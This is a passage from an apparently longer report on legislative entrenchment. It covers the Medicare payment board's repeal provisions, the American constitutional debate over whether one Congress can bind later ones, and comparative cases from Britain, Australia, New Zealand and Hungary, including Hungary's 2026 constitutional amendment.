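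Some commentators read these provisions as banning repeal at any other time. In *Congress Should Repeal the IPAB, Even Though Obamacare Says It Can't*, Blackman (2015) quoted a lawyer who described them that way. Blackman argued that a later Congress could judge the ban unconstitutional and ignore it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, also described the Act as expressly limiting Congress's power to amend these parts.

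The text applied the deadline and the three-fifths requirement only to a resolution using the special procedure, not to an ordinary bill. The House Committee on Ways and Means noted in *Protecting Seniors Access to Medicare Act* (2017) that repeal efforts in other years would simply lack the special Senate procedure.

That procedure gave supporters little advantage. In the House it offered no faster route to the floor, and it raised the votes needed from a simple majority to 261 if all 435 seats were filled. In the Senate it prevented a filibuster but still required 60 votes for passage, about as many as supporters would need to end a filibuster of an ordinary bill.

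The ban on considering changes was broader, because a bill abolishing the board would also delete the protected subsection. But the ban was a rule of procedure, and the same subsection contained a reservation clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* described the provisions as an attempt to "entrench" the procedures, doubted that they could be enforced, and noted that a House special rule could waive any objection to a repeal bill. The House removed the obstacle even earlier, by adopting rules on the opening days of the Congresses that began in 2013, 2015 and 2017 which provided that the subsection would not apply.

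Another provision could have caused more trouble because Congress used "and" to join the two events that would stop the secretary from carrying out a proposal: a law replacing the proposal, and the 2017 resolution. Read literally, the provision would have required the secretary, from 2020, to carry out the board's proposals even after Congress replaced them, unless the 2017 resolution had also passed. The Congressional Research Service treated the two events as alternatives. Even on the literal reading, a later law clearly forbidding the secretary to act would have prevailed under the last-in-time rule.

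### How the board ended

The courts never ruled on these provisions. Eric Novack, an orthopedic surgeon in Arizona, challenged the board, but on the ground that Congress had given it too much lawmaking power. Medicare made up 12.5% of his practice's patient payments, and he feared that the board would reduce them.

Judge Susan Graber, writing for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel in *Coons v. Lew* (2014), held that the case was unripe, meaning it had come too early. The board could not recommend cuts to payments like Novack's until 2019, and might never do so. The panel threw out a lower court's ruling for the government and ordered the claim dismissed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015.

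The board never had any members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), no president had nominated anyone because Medicare spending had not grown fast enough to require a proposal. Official projections in 2015 and 2016 had put the first trigger in 2017, but newer ones put it in 2021. Congress also repeatedly took back the board's funding.

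Early in 2017 members of both parties introduced resolutions with the prescribed wording, but Congress enacted none of them by the August deadline. On November 2, after the special window had closed, the House voted 307 to 111 to pass an ordinary bill repealing the board.

Congress completed the repeal in a budget law that President Trump signed on February 9, 2018. Section 52001(a) of that law (*115th Congress Public Law 123*) repeals the whole section of the Social Security Act that had created the board, including the provisions meant to protect it. The *2020 US Code* lists the section as repealed.

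The House passed the budget law 240 to 186, 21 votes short of the three-fifths of the full House that the 2017 resolution would have needed. The Senate passed it 71 to 28, more than enough to waive the ban on considering changes, so the repeal did not test whether that ban could have stopped a Senate majority of fewer than 60.

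## Does the US Constitution forbid entrenchment, or have judges only assumed so?

Nothing in the Constitution expressly forbids Congress from binding its successors. American judges have repeated the rule against entrenchment since 1810, but they have seldom explained where in the Constitution it comes from. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the rule has no sound basis in the Constitution or anywhere else, and that legislatures should be free to bind later ones within the Constitution's other limits.

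Most scholars who have written about the question think the Constitution forbids entrenchment. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) lists fourteen of them. They give different reasons, and Posner and Vermeule, who defend entrenchment, concluded that nobody had found a good one. They were right about several. The best replies to them rely on the difference between making a law and amending the Constitution, because individual clauses settle very little.

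### A law that forbids its own repeal

Posner and Vermeule start with a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. Suppose 55% of a later legislature wants to allow bicycles. The two-thirds requirement protects only the ban, so the majority can first repeal the requirement by an ordinary vote and then repeal the ban. It might do both at once, because a new law allowing bicycles would arguably repeal the requirement by implication.

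The first legislature could add another clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the first requirement. The later majority would then repeal the new clause first, and a third clause would only add one more repeal. Posner and Vermeule end this regress with a clause that also protects itself, requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the clause, so a simple majority can repeal neither.

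That solves the logical puzzle, but careful wording cannot give a legislature authority it lacks. Judges and legislators who believe that no legislature can bind its successors will ignore the self-protecting clause too, while those who accept entrenchment may treat the two-step repeal as a violation even when the clause doesn't mention itself. Posner and Vermeule credit the law professor David Strauss with a version of this point, without deciding whether it improves on their own solution.

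A majority could also evade the ban without repealing it. It could redefine "bicycle" to cover only machines made before 1900 and call the newer ones "shmicycles". It could order the park police to concentrate on littering, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, cites a case from the Book of Esther. A Persian king had ordered the killing of the Jews and could not revoke a sealed edict, so he issued a second one that let the Jews defend themselves, and more than 75,000 people died.

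Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already deal with disguised conflicts, as when a taxpayer relabels a transaction or a state law quietly undercuts a federal one. If evasion made entrenchment impossible, they argue, it would make constitutions impossible too. This answers the logical objection well, but it assumes that somebody will object when a later legislature evades an entrenched rule by relabeling what it regulates.

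### Does it matter whether courts would enforce it?

Posner and Vermeule argue that a later legislature has a legal duty to obey entrenched laws, and that a contrary statute would be illegal even if no judge could strike it down. They take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. In *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, Sterk (2003) objects that leaving out the courts makes their case incoherent.

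That is too harsh, because law can bind officials even when no court enforces it. Members of Congress follow many procedural rules that judges will not enforce against them. But judges can't always avoid the question. Suppose the later legislature votes 55 to 45 to allow bicycles, and the police prosecute a cyclist under the old ban. To convict or acquit, the judge has to decide which law is in force.

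The Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Dorsey*, which involved an 1871 statute that demanded express wording from later Congresses. Posner and Vermeule had cited the statute as an example of partial entrenchment and saw no objection to it on that ground, but all nine justices later agreed that its demand could not bind a later Congress.

### What Article I leaves open

Article I gives Congress "All legislative Powers herein granted". Opponents of entrenchment argue that legislative power, as lawyers traditionally understood it, did not include the power to bind a later legislature. Posner and Vermeule answer that the clause separates lawmaking from the work of the president and the courts and does not divide power among successive Congresses.

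They also point out that the drafters wrote down some traditional limits on legislatures, such as the ban on *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time, but included no ban on entrenchment. Nor has anyone treated everything Blackstone wrote about legislation as part of the Constitution. For example, Blackstone held that repealing a repeal revives the original law, and Congress changed that rule by statute.

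Doran finds this argument weak because Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so the absence of a ban doesn't establish a power to entrench. Posner and Vermeule answer that the Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and courts have long read "necessary" to mean useful. A promise that later majorities cannot break will sometimes be useful. Whether such a promise is "proper" is harder to say, since that depends on whether the Constitution contains the disputed rule against entrenchment.

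Blackstone argued that a legislature cannot bind its successors because every legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that a rule allowing each legislature to bind the next also treats them equally. Doran quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who compares two kinds of all-powerful God. One has the same powers at every moment and so can never give any up, while the other can limit what he can do later.

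Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, tried to settle the question with the Rules of Proceedings Clause. On Doran's account, they read it as guaranteeing each Congress the same full control over how it passes laws. If one Congress requires a two-thirds vote for a tax bill in the next, the later Congress loses some of that control. Doran objects that the first Congress also loses some control if it cannot impose the requirement. He adds that Chemerinsky had earlier written that the clause does not deal with timing.

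Doran is right that the words fit both readings, but a Congress loses more by being bound than by being unable to bind its successors. A bound Congress cannot decide what the law should be now, whereas one that merely lacks the power to bind can still make whatever laws it likes for its own term, and those laws last until someone repeals them. The House also reads the clause as Roberts and Chemerinsky do. Their argument is most convincing for rules about voting and debate, and less so for a statute that simply forbids a policy change.

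### The comparison with sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Nobody doubts that Congress may write one. Posner and Vermeule call sunset clauses the mirror image of entrenchment. A sunset clause prevents a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing, while an entrenching clause prevents it from repealing a law. They ask why sunset clauses should be valid and entrenching clauses void.

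A later majority can revive an expired law by passing it again in the ordinary way, but no ordinary vote can remove a law that bans its own repeal. Posner and Vermeule object that this distinction assumes what it is meant to prove, that a later Congress has a right to get its way by passing a law. But the Constitution sets out a procedure for getting one's way by passing a law and none for getting it by inaction.

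Defenders of entrenchment respond that a properly enacted law can still lack force. A censorship law that Congress passed by the correct steps, for example, would be void under the First Amendment. But in that case the Constitution overrides the statute. Their argument requires an older statute to override a newer one, and the comparison with sunset clauses gives no reason why it should.

Their comparison with delegation has the same weakness. When Congress gives decisions to an independent body such as the Federal Reserve, later majorities may find it difficult to interfere. But they can take the power back by passing a law, as Congress did when it abolished the Medicare board.

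### Both sides claim Madison

Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of February 1790, which divided political acts into constitutions, "Laws involving stipulations which render them irrevocable at the will of the Legislature", and ordinary laws. Posner and Vermeule conclude that Madison accepted entrenching statutes.

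The letter gives them little support. A stipulation is a term of an agreement, and Madison's examples of the second class are public debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion. He thought later generations should repay these debts because they share the benefit. That resembles the exception for contracts in *Fletcher v. Peck*. Congress could not use it to make a policy permanent merely by declaring the policy permanent.

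Two other passages in the letter fit badly with entrenchment. Madison wrote that people must obey laws made before their time because they have tacitly agreed to them, and that their agreement can be inferred "where no positive dissent appears". A majority that votes for repeal has plainly dissented. When he considered requiring more than a majority for a decision, he assigned that choice to a society's "fundamental constitution". But he was not discussing laws that ban their own repeal, so the letter doesn't settle the matter.

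Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that the Constitution's framers adopted the traditional Anglo-American practice against entrenchment, so the ban is part of the document's original meaning. They rely on early comments by Madison that previous writers on entrenchment had overlooked.

Posner and Vermeule had anticipated an argument from tradition. They doubted that the tradition was uniform, since the British Parliament meant its unions with Scotland and Ireland to be permanent. They also noted that Alexander Hamilton called the last-in-time rule a "mere rule of construction" when he defended it in *The Federalist*. A legislature could perhaps override such a rule by making its intention clear.

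They also thought it self-defeating to use the practice of past legislatures to prove that past legislatures cannot bind anyone. This misses the point, because Rappaport and McGinnis use that practice as evidence of what the Constitution meant when the states ratified it, and everyone in the debate accepts that the Constitution binds Congress. Rappaport and McGinnis have the better historical case, although it depends on reading an unstated assumption into the text.

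### Amending the Constitution by majority vote

Under Article V of the Constitution, an amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued in 1995 that entrenchment would let Congress avoid this procedure. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, quotes their example of a Senate rule that prohibits tax increases. If no later Senate could change the rule, it would work like a constitutional ban.

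Posner and Vermeule deny that an entrenched statute is an amendment, because it could not give Congress new powers or take away constitutional rights, and a real amendment could override it. They describe it as a third kind of law, stronger than an ordinary statute and weaker than the Constitution, and find nothing in Article V about whether such a law may exist.

They also use Article V to support their own case. It provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the framers entrenched one provision even against later amendments. They ask why a legislature can't bind later legislatures if the makers of a constitution can bind later constitution-makers. Doran replies that this shows only that the Constitution allows entrenchment in particular cases. One could add that when the framers wanted to entrench something, they put it in the Constitution.

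Posner and Vermeule are right that an entrenched statute would not formally be an amendment. But if every seat is filled and everyone votes, 218 representatives, 51 senators and a willing president could enact an unrepealable statute. Removing it would normally take a constitutional amendment, which requires 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 states. A bare majority could therefore give its policy the protection that Article V reserves for measures with far wider support. This is the strongest objection to their theory, and it applies whether or not the statute is called an amendment.

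The objection has less force against a milder clause, such as one requiring 60% for repeal. But some scholars argue that the Constitution implicitly makes a simple majority enough to pass any ordinary law. If so, Congress could not require two-thirds to repeal the bicycle ban, even if entrenchment is otherwise allowed. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge this but treat it as a separate question and leave it open. Flat bans on repeal avoid this problem, but they are the clauses that most resemble constitutional amendments.

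### Does a legislature's authority end at the next election?

Julian Eule found the rule against entrenchment in the Constitution's provisions for regular elections. He described legislators as agents of the voters, with a mandate limited in time as well as in subject, who cannot bind the voters after that mandate ends. He counted temporary bans on repeal as entrenchment too, so by his account Congress would exceed its mandate even if it protected the AI expert body from repeal only until 2040.

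Ordinary statutes also outlast the Congress that passed them, so if a mandate ends at the next election, perhaps every law should end then too. Eule answered that later Congresses accept old laws by choosing not to repeal them. Posner and Vermeule object that repeal takes time and political effort, so even an ordinary law burdens people who never agreed to it.

Posner and Vermeule illustrate this with the park. Suppose the first legislature replaces the concrete paths with gravel instead of entrenching the bicycle ban. A later majority wants bicycles in the park but will not appropriate the money to repave. In both cases, an earlier majority's decision keeps cyclists out. They see no reason to allow the gravel and forbid the entrenching clause. Eule had already conceded that all legislation entrenches to some degree. For example, if Congress refused to fund nuclear weapons in 1981, a later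 Congress could not recover the lost time.

The examples show that every legislature inherits the effects of earlier decisions. But the later legislature with the gravel paths can still decide whether repaving is worth the money, and 51% of its members can order it. Under the clause, the same 51% could agree to pay any price and still lose. Eule's theory is consistent with allowing the gravel and forbidding the clause, because only the clause takes the decision away from the voters' current representatives.

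Posner and Vermeule also compare Congress to a company's board. Shareholders let a board sign contracts that last long after the directors have left, and voters might want Congress to have the same power. But a new board can usually break an old contract and pay damages. The comparison therefore supports the result in *Winstar*, where the government owed money but the new law stood, but not a law that successors cannot repeal even by paying damages.

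Eule has a harder time explaining why the Constitution should bind people who never voted for it. His answer was that it comes from the people themselves, who elected the conventions that ratified it. But he also quoted Noah Webster, who pointed out in the late 1780s that conventions usually contained much the same men as legislatures and were "neither wiser nor better". Eule put off a full answer. Posner and Vermeule go further, arguing that anyone who thinks today's majority must always be free to rule should reject constitutions too. Critics of entrenchment can avoid that conclusion only by claiming that the process behind the Constitution gave it an authority that no ordinary Congress has.

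### How ordinary politics protects a policy

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) question why lawyers worry so much about formal entrenchment when politicians can get the same result by other means. They imagine a coalition that has won power, expects to lose it soon, and wants strict climate regulation to last. It could seek a constitutional amendment, pass an unrepealable statute, or change the election rules to favor its own candidates. It could also create tradable emissions permits, so that businesses with a stake in the system would lobby to keep it.

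They call this last kind of strategy functional entrenchment. Their best example is Social Security, the American public pension program. No special rule protects it from repeal, but President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that its beneficiaries would defend it, and it has been hard to cut.

The same methods can weaken opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor.

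Levinson and Sachs consider whether formal entrenchment should be treated more strictly because it might do more harm or be easier to identify. Neither reason fully persuades them, but the second seems stronger than they allow. A judge can find a no-repeal clause by reading the statute, but to strike down a program for winning loyal supporters, the judge would have to condemn much successful legislation.

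The two methods also differ in what prevents repeal. Members of Congress could cut Social Security by an ordinary law, but they don't because they fear the voters. A valid no-repeal clause would bind Congress even if every member wanted to repeal the law. Levinson and Sachs therefore show that a legislature may not need formal entrenchment, without showing that the Constitution permits it.

Doran makes a similar distinction between hard entrenchment, which strictly binds a later majority, and soft entrenchment, which only makes change more difficult. He thinks hard entrenchment probably doesn't exist in federal law. Soft entrenchment is widespread, but it can be very weak. In 2011, for example, Congress set spending caps for the next decade and backed them with automatic cuts, but each of the next three Congresses relaxed the caps.

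Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment makes legal changes smaller as well as rarer. Gilbert (2019) complains in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that legal scholars have made little progress in resolving the conflict between stability and majority rule.

### Would a guaranteed vote become binding?

Posner and Vermeule devote about a page to statutes that regulate Congress's internal procedures. They call such a statute a "hybrid entrenchment" if it does not let each chamber change the procedure on its own, because the statute would then bind the chamber's later rules. They knew of no real example, since every statute of this kind they had found contained a reservation clause preserving that power. The War Powers Resolution, however, does not contain one.

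On their theory, Congress does not need a reservation clause merely to avoid entrenchment. But they mention the objections Bruhl takes more seriously, about each chamber sharing control of its procedure with the other chamber and the president. They call these "sketchy" and do not decide whether the objections succeed.

Their theory would therefore do little by itself to make the AI emergency law binding on later Congresses. If the law contains a reservation clause, Congress has not tried to bind anyone. Leaving the clause out might not be enough, because Posner and Vermeule accept that courts could presume a statute does not entrench itself unless it expressly says so. Congress would have to write that neither chamber may cancel the vote without, say, a two-thirds majority, and that changing this rule requires the same majority.

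Suppose a statute entrenched an expedited vote, and a later House majority canceled the vote by adopting a special rule. If Posner and Vermeule are right and the objections about sharing control fail, the House would have broken the law. But Doran argues that this would have no practical effect, because each chamber is the final judge of its own procedure and its decision to ignore an old requirement would stand.

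Doran applies this argument to all hard entrenchment, but it is much stronger for a promised vote than for a ban on repeal. When Congress repeals a protected law, a case like the cyclist's may require a judge to choose between two statutes. If the House instead refuses to hold a promised vote, there is no second statute, and no case forces a judge to decide whether the refusal was legal.

Each chamber could avoid the objections about sharing control by protecting the vote in its own rules rather than in a statute. Posner and Vermeule regard the Senate's rules on ending debate as a classic example of this kind of entrenchment, and they consider it valid. Rappaport disagrees, arguing in Law & Liberty's *Why a Majority of the Senate Can Change the Filibuster Rule* that the Constitution gives a Senate majority the power to change those rules.

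In 1995, however, according to Point of Order, he and McGinnis had argued that a chamber could not require more than a majority to change a rule, but did not have to guarantee that a majority could always get a vote on changing it. Point of Order argues that requiring such a guarantee would threaten every legislative rule, because any rule can stop a majority from acting at once. Its earlier post, *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), gives the example of a state whose capital is Springfield. The legislature cannot make that choice unrepealable, but either chamber could require a particular committee to approve any bill to move the capital.

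On the 1995 view, the House could protect the AI vote by imposing a 15-day wait on any proposal to cancel it. A majority could still change the rule, but not in time to stop a vote due within ten days. The protection would work only if the House enforced its own rule, and the majority that wanted to cancel the vote would decide any appeal.

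## What happens in countries where a legislature can partly bind later ones?

Some courts outside the United States enforce limits that one legislature has placed on the next. Australian courts have done so because a law ranking above ordinary statutes supported the limit. Britain has no such law, and its Parliament once required two-thirds of MPs to approve an early election, then called one by passing an ordinary Act. Hungary's governing party prevented a simple majority from changing hundreds of laws, and that protection lasted until its opponents won two-thirds of the seats in 2026.

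### Dicey's Parliament and Hart's two versions of it

The traditional British view comes from A. V. Dicey, an Oxford law professor who published a book on the constitution in 1885. He wrote that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and that no court may set its laws aside. On this view Parliament cannot bind its successors, because each Parliament must be able to repeal any earlier law.

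Dicey also relied on history. When England and Scotland united in 1707, the legislation required professors at Scottish universities to accept the Church of Scotland's Confession of Faith, and declared that this requirement would last forever. Parliament dropped it for most professors in 1853. Dicey accepted that Parliament could give up its power entirely, for example by transferring it to another body, but he thought it could not keep that power and put one subject out of its reach.

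English judges took the same view in *Ellen Street Estates v. Minister of Health* (1934). A 1919 Act on compensation for land provided that inconsistent rules in other Acts would have no effect. A 1925 Act then set lower compensation for slum property, and a landowner argued that the 1919 Act still governed. The Court of Appeal applied the 1925 Act. Lord Justice Maugham wrote that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation".

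In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart used his two kinds of all-powerful God, which came up in the American debate, to show that Dicey's conclusion is not logically necessary. A parliament with "continuing" power is always free, even from its own earlier decisions. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can use it once to limit itself for good. If each passed a law that nobody may ever abolish jury trials, then abolished them a year later, the abolition would be valid in the parliament with continuing power and void in the one with self-embracing power.

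Both arrangements are coherent. Hart thought a country's arrangement depends on the rule its judges and officials actually follow when deciding what counts as law. In Britain the arrangement was continuing power, but Hart saw that the rule was not fully settled. It might forbid Parliament to put a subject off limits but still allow Parliament to change the steps for making a law on that subject.

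### The New South Wales referendum clause

A manner-and-form requirement is a legal condition on how a later law must be passed. The leading case is *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan*, which arose from a dispute over the Australian state's upper house, the Legislative Council.

In 1929 a conservative government expected a future Labor government to try to abolish the Council, so it added section 7A to the state's constitution, which was an ordinary Act of the state parliament. Under section 7A, a bill to abolish the Council could not go to the governor for approval until voters had passed it in a referendum. The same condition applied to any bill repealing section 7A.

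Labor won the 1930 election under Jack Lang. That December both houses passed one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, and the government planned no referendum on either. Two members of the Council asked the state's Supreme Court to stop ministers from presenting the bills to the governor. The court granted an injunction. The High Court of Australia upheld it by three votes to two in 1931, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, upheld it in 1932.

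The judges relied on the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute that the state parliament could not override. Section 5 gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed those laws in the "manner and form" required by the law then in force. Lang's government argued that full power included the power to repeal section 7A in the ordinary way. The Privy Council held that the power depended on following the required manner and form, and that section 7A was part of the law in force when the bills passed.

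The Council survived. Voters approved a reformed version of it in 1933 and rejected a proposal to abolish it in 1961.

The ruling is narrow because section 5, like the 1986 statute that replaced it for the Australian states, attached its condition only to laws about the legislature's own constitution, powers and procedure. A state parliament could protect its upper house this way, but it would have much more trouble protecting an ordinary law, such as a ban on bicycles in a park. In *West Lakes v. South Australia* (1980), a developer claimed that the state had promised not to change certain rules without the developer's consent. The court held that a private company's veto was not a manner-and-form requirement.

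### Would British judges follow Trethowan?

Owen Dixon, one of the High Court judges in *Trethowan*, thought something similar could happen in Britain. He suggested that if Parliament required a referendum before anyone presented a particular repeal bill for royal assent, presenting the bill without one would be unlawful. He thought the courts might then have to consider whether Parliament had really exercised its power.

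Britain's highest court considered a related question in *Jackson v. Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Act 1911 had let the House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after a two-year delay. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to pass a second Act, which cut the delay to one year, and in 2004 it used the shorter procedure to ban hunting with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use the 1911 procedure to loosen that same procedure. All nine judges disagreed and upheld the ban.

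Lord Steyn wrote that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both houses for a specific purpose, and that nobody could then disregard the requirement. Baroness Hale reasoned that if Parliament can redefine itself "downwards", by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to redefine itself "upwards", by requiring a special majority or a referendum. Lord Hope, however, repeated the traditional rule that no Parliament can bind its successors.

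Under an exception in the 1911 Act, the Commons cannot extend a Parliament's life beyond five years without the Lords. Several of the judges thought the Commons could not get around this by first deleting the exception and then extending its own term, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought it could.

These remarks are not binding, because the case concerned laws that made legislating easier. They show that several senior judges were open to Dixon's idea, but no British court has yet refused to apply an Act because Parliament ignored a special majority that an earlier Act required. In *Allister* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that recent Brexit legislation prevailed over a trade guarantee in the Acts that united Britain and Ireland in 1800.

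### The two-thirds vote that Parliament went around

Before 2011, a British prime minister could in practice choose the date of an election. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections five years apart and allowed an earlier one in two ways. The Commons could pass a motion for an early election with the votes of two-thirds of all its seats (434 of 650). Or it could pass a motion of no confidence in the government by simple majority, and an election would follow unless the Commons expressed confidence in a government within 14 days.

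Theresa May used the first route in 2017, winning by 522 votes to 13. Boris Johnson, who had no majority, tried it three times in the autumn of 2019 and never got more than 299 votes. Most Labour MPs abstained because they did not trust Johnson to rule out leaving the European Union without a deal. Under a two-thirds rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The day after the third defeat, Johnson's government introduced a short bill setting an election for December 12 "in consequence of the passing of this Act". The bill left the two-thirds rule in place. That rule applied only to a motion under the 2011 Act, so a new Act could order the election without meeting it. The bill needed a simple majority in each house and became law within three days.

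The Commons passed the bill by 438 votes to 20, four more than the two-thirds rule would have required. Labour had switched to supporting an election that morning. Its leaders said the European Union's agreement to a delay had removed the immediate danger of leaving without a deal. But two smaller opposition parties had already proposed a bill of their own, so Labour could probably no longer prevent an election by abstaining. The option of passing a bill by simple majority may therefore have mattered most before the vote, by influencing Labour's decision to switch.

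A bill carried some risk for the government because MPs could amend it. They came within 20 votes of moving the election to December 9. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022, again by ordinary majorities.

### New Zealand's 60% clause for water

New Zealand has a single-chamber parliament and no constitution that ranks above its statutes, but since 1956 it has protected a few electoral rules, including the voting age and the maximum length of a parliament. Changing them requires a vote of 75% of all MPs or a referendum. The section that imposes this condition is not itself protected, so in theory a simple majority could repeal it and then change the rules, but the main parties have always treated it as binding.

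In November 2022 New Zealand's Labour government was passing a bill to move water services from local councils to four large public bodies. Eugenie Sage, a Green MP, proposed requiring the votes of 60% of MPs for any later parliament to undo the clause on public ownership. Parliament's rules required the proposal itself to win the same majority. Sage's proposal used 60% rather than the usual 75% because Labour and the Greens together held a share of the seats between those two figures. They adopted it while the House was sitting under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate, and few people noticed at first.

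Constitutional lawyers then objected in an open letter. Even supporters of public ownership could worry about the precedent. If a government could protect its water policy with a 60% voting threshold, the next one could do the same for tax cuts or prison sentences. Chris Hipkins, who managed the government's business in the House, called the clause a mistake, and Parliament removed it in December before the bill became law.

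In February 2024 a new coalition with 68 of 123 seats, about 55%, repealed the whole scheme. If the 60% clause had survived, the coalition would have had to find opposition votes, drop part of its repeal, or ignore the clause and let a court decide whether it was binding.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary is a harder case because its two-thirds rules had the legal support that the British and New Zealand ones lacked. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, the next year. The constitution lists subjects that parliament must regulate through "cardinal laws". Molnár (2026) explains in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments") that changing a cardinal law takes two-thirds of the members present.

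Before Fidesz, Hungary used two-thirds laws mostly for basic institutions. Fidesz extended them to much more of ordinary policy. In *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, Gizińska (2026) counts around 35 areas, from family policy to taxation, and Molnár reports that Fidesz passed several hundred such laws.

Suppose a party opposed to Fidesz had won 110 of the 199 seats and wanted to change the basic rules of the pension system. With every member present, it would have needed 133 votes, including 23 from its opponents. It could not have first removed the two-thirds requirement for pensions, because that requirement was in the constitution, and amending the constitution takes two-thirds of all members. If it had passed an ordinary law anyway, the Constitutional Court, whose judges the Fidesz majority had chosen for 12-year terms, could have annulled it.

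The budget was even more exposed, because parliament could not adopt one without the approval of a three-member Budget Council. If public debt was already above half of national income, the council could refuse a budget that would increase it. If there was no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve parliament. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) points out that this gave a body of Fidesz appointees significant leverage over any new government.

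The two-thirds threshold sometimes constrained Fidesz too. The party lost its supermajority in a 2015 by-election, and in 2016 a constitutional amendment against European Union migrant quotas fell two votes short. But Fidesz held two-thirds for most of its 16 years in power, so it could usually change its own cardinal laws.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned that using cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority, for so many subjects could harm democratic principles. When most subjects require that majority, a newly elected government without it may be able to change little.

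Such protections can fail. Hungary's old constitution required four-fifths of MPs to approve the procedure for drafting a new one, but Fidesz overrode this rule in 2010 with its two-thirds majority (Dobszay, 2026, *Jogalkotási önkény Fidesz módra*). It could do so because the old constitution let two-thirds of MPs amend any provision, including the four-fifths rule.

### After the April 2026 election

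On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won two-thirds of the seats itself. On July 13 parliament adopted the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, according to Xinhua's *La Hongrie adopte un amendement constitutionnel autorisant la destitution du président* (2026). The 52 members from Fidesz and its ally stayed out of the chamber, according to Népszava's *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény 17. módosítását, Sulyok Tamás búcsúzhat a köztársasági elnöki posztjától* (2026). Their absence did not affect the outcome, because the amendment needed 133 votes regardless of attendance.

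The amendment moved taxation, public finances, state assets and farmland sales into ordinary law. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) also lists the basic pension rules, the institutions that oversee freedom of information, and some matters concerning the central bank and the State Audit Office. The amendment abolished the Budget Council's veto as well. In its reasons for the draft, the government argued that the old list of two-thirds subjects unnecessarily restricted any smaller democratic majority. It proposed keeping that threshold for matters it considered essential to a stable democracy, such as electoral law and the workings of the Constitutional Court.

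The amendment also removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous majority had elected. In June, Sulyok had asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use constitutional amendments to end officials' terms, but the court never ruled on the question. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026).

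Tisza therefore followed the procedure that Fidesz had written. If it had won 130 seats, it would have formed a government but left the cardinal laws largely as they were. Hungary's electoral system helps explain why Tisza won enough seats to change them. The system gives the largest party a big seat bonus, and in 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote. This made it easy for one party to entrench its policies alone, but it also gave a successful challenger a realistic chance of undoing them.

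Tisza has also used entrenchment. The amendment gave constitutional status to a new office for recovering public assets, and CMS notes that only another constitutional amendment could now abolish it. Parliament will elect the office's leaders by a two-thirds vote for six-year terms, and a cardinal law will govern its organization.

Lawyers who support restoring the rule of law in Hungary still criticized the process. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) describe the cut in the number of subjects that require a two-thirds majority as controversial, and would have left it to the debate on a new constitution. The public had only five days to comment on the draft. Their human rights organization, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, had urged the government in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026)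 to explain its reasons in detail, partly to make it harder for a later supermajority to cite the amendment as a precedent.

On December 4 the government opened public comment, until January 15, on a bill setting out how the new constitution will be drafted, and Magyar expects the work to take about a year and include a referendum (Molnár, 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reports that Tisza also wants to make two-thirds majorities harder to win. If it succeeds, laws on any subjects that still require a two-thirds vote will become much harder for later governments to change.

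### What made the limits hold

The most important factor was a higher law that required judges to enforce the condition. In New South Wales this was a British statute, so the judges did not have to decide whether one state parliament could outrank another. In Hungary it was the constitution. A British or New Zealand judge would have only two Acts of equal rank to compare and would normally apply the later one, as an American judge would.

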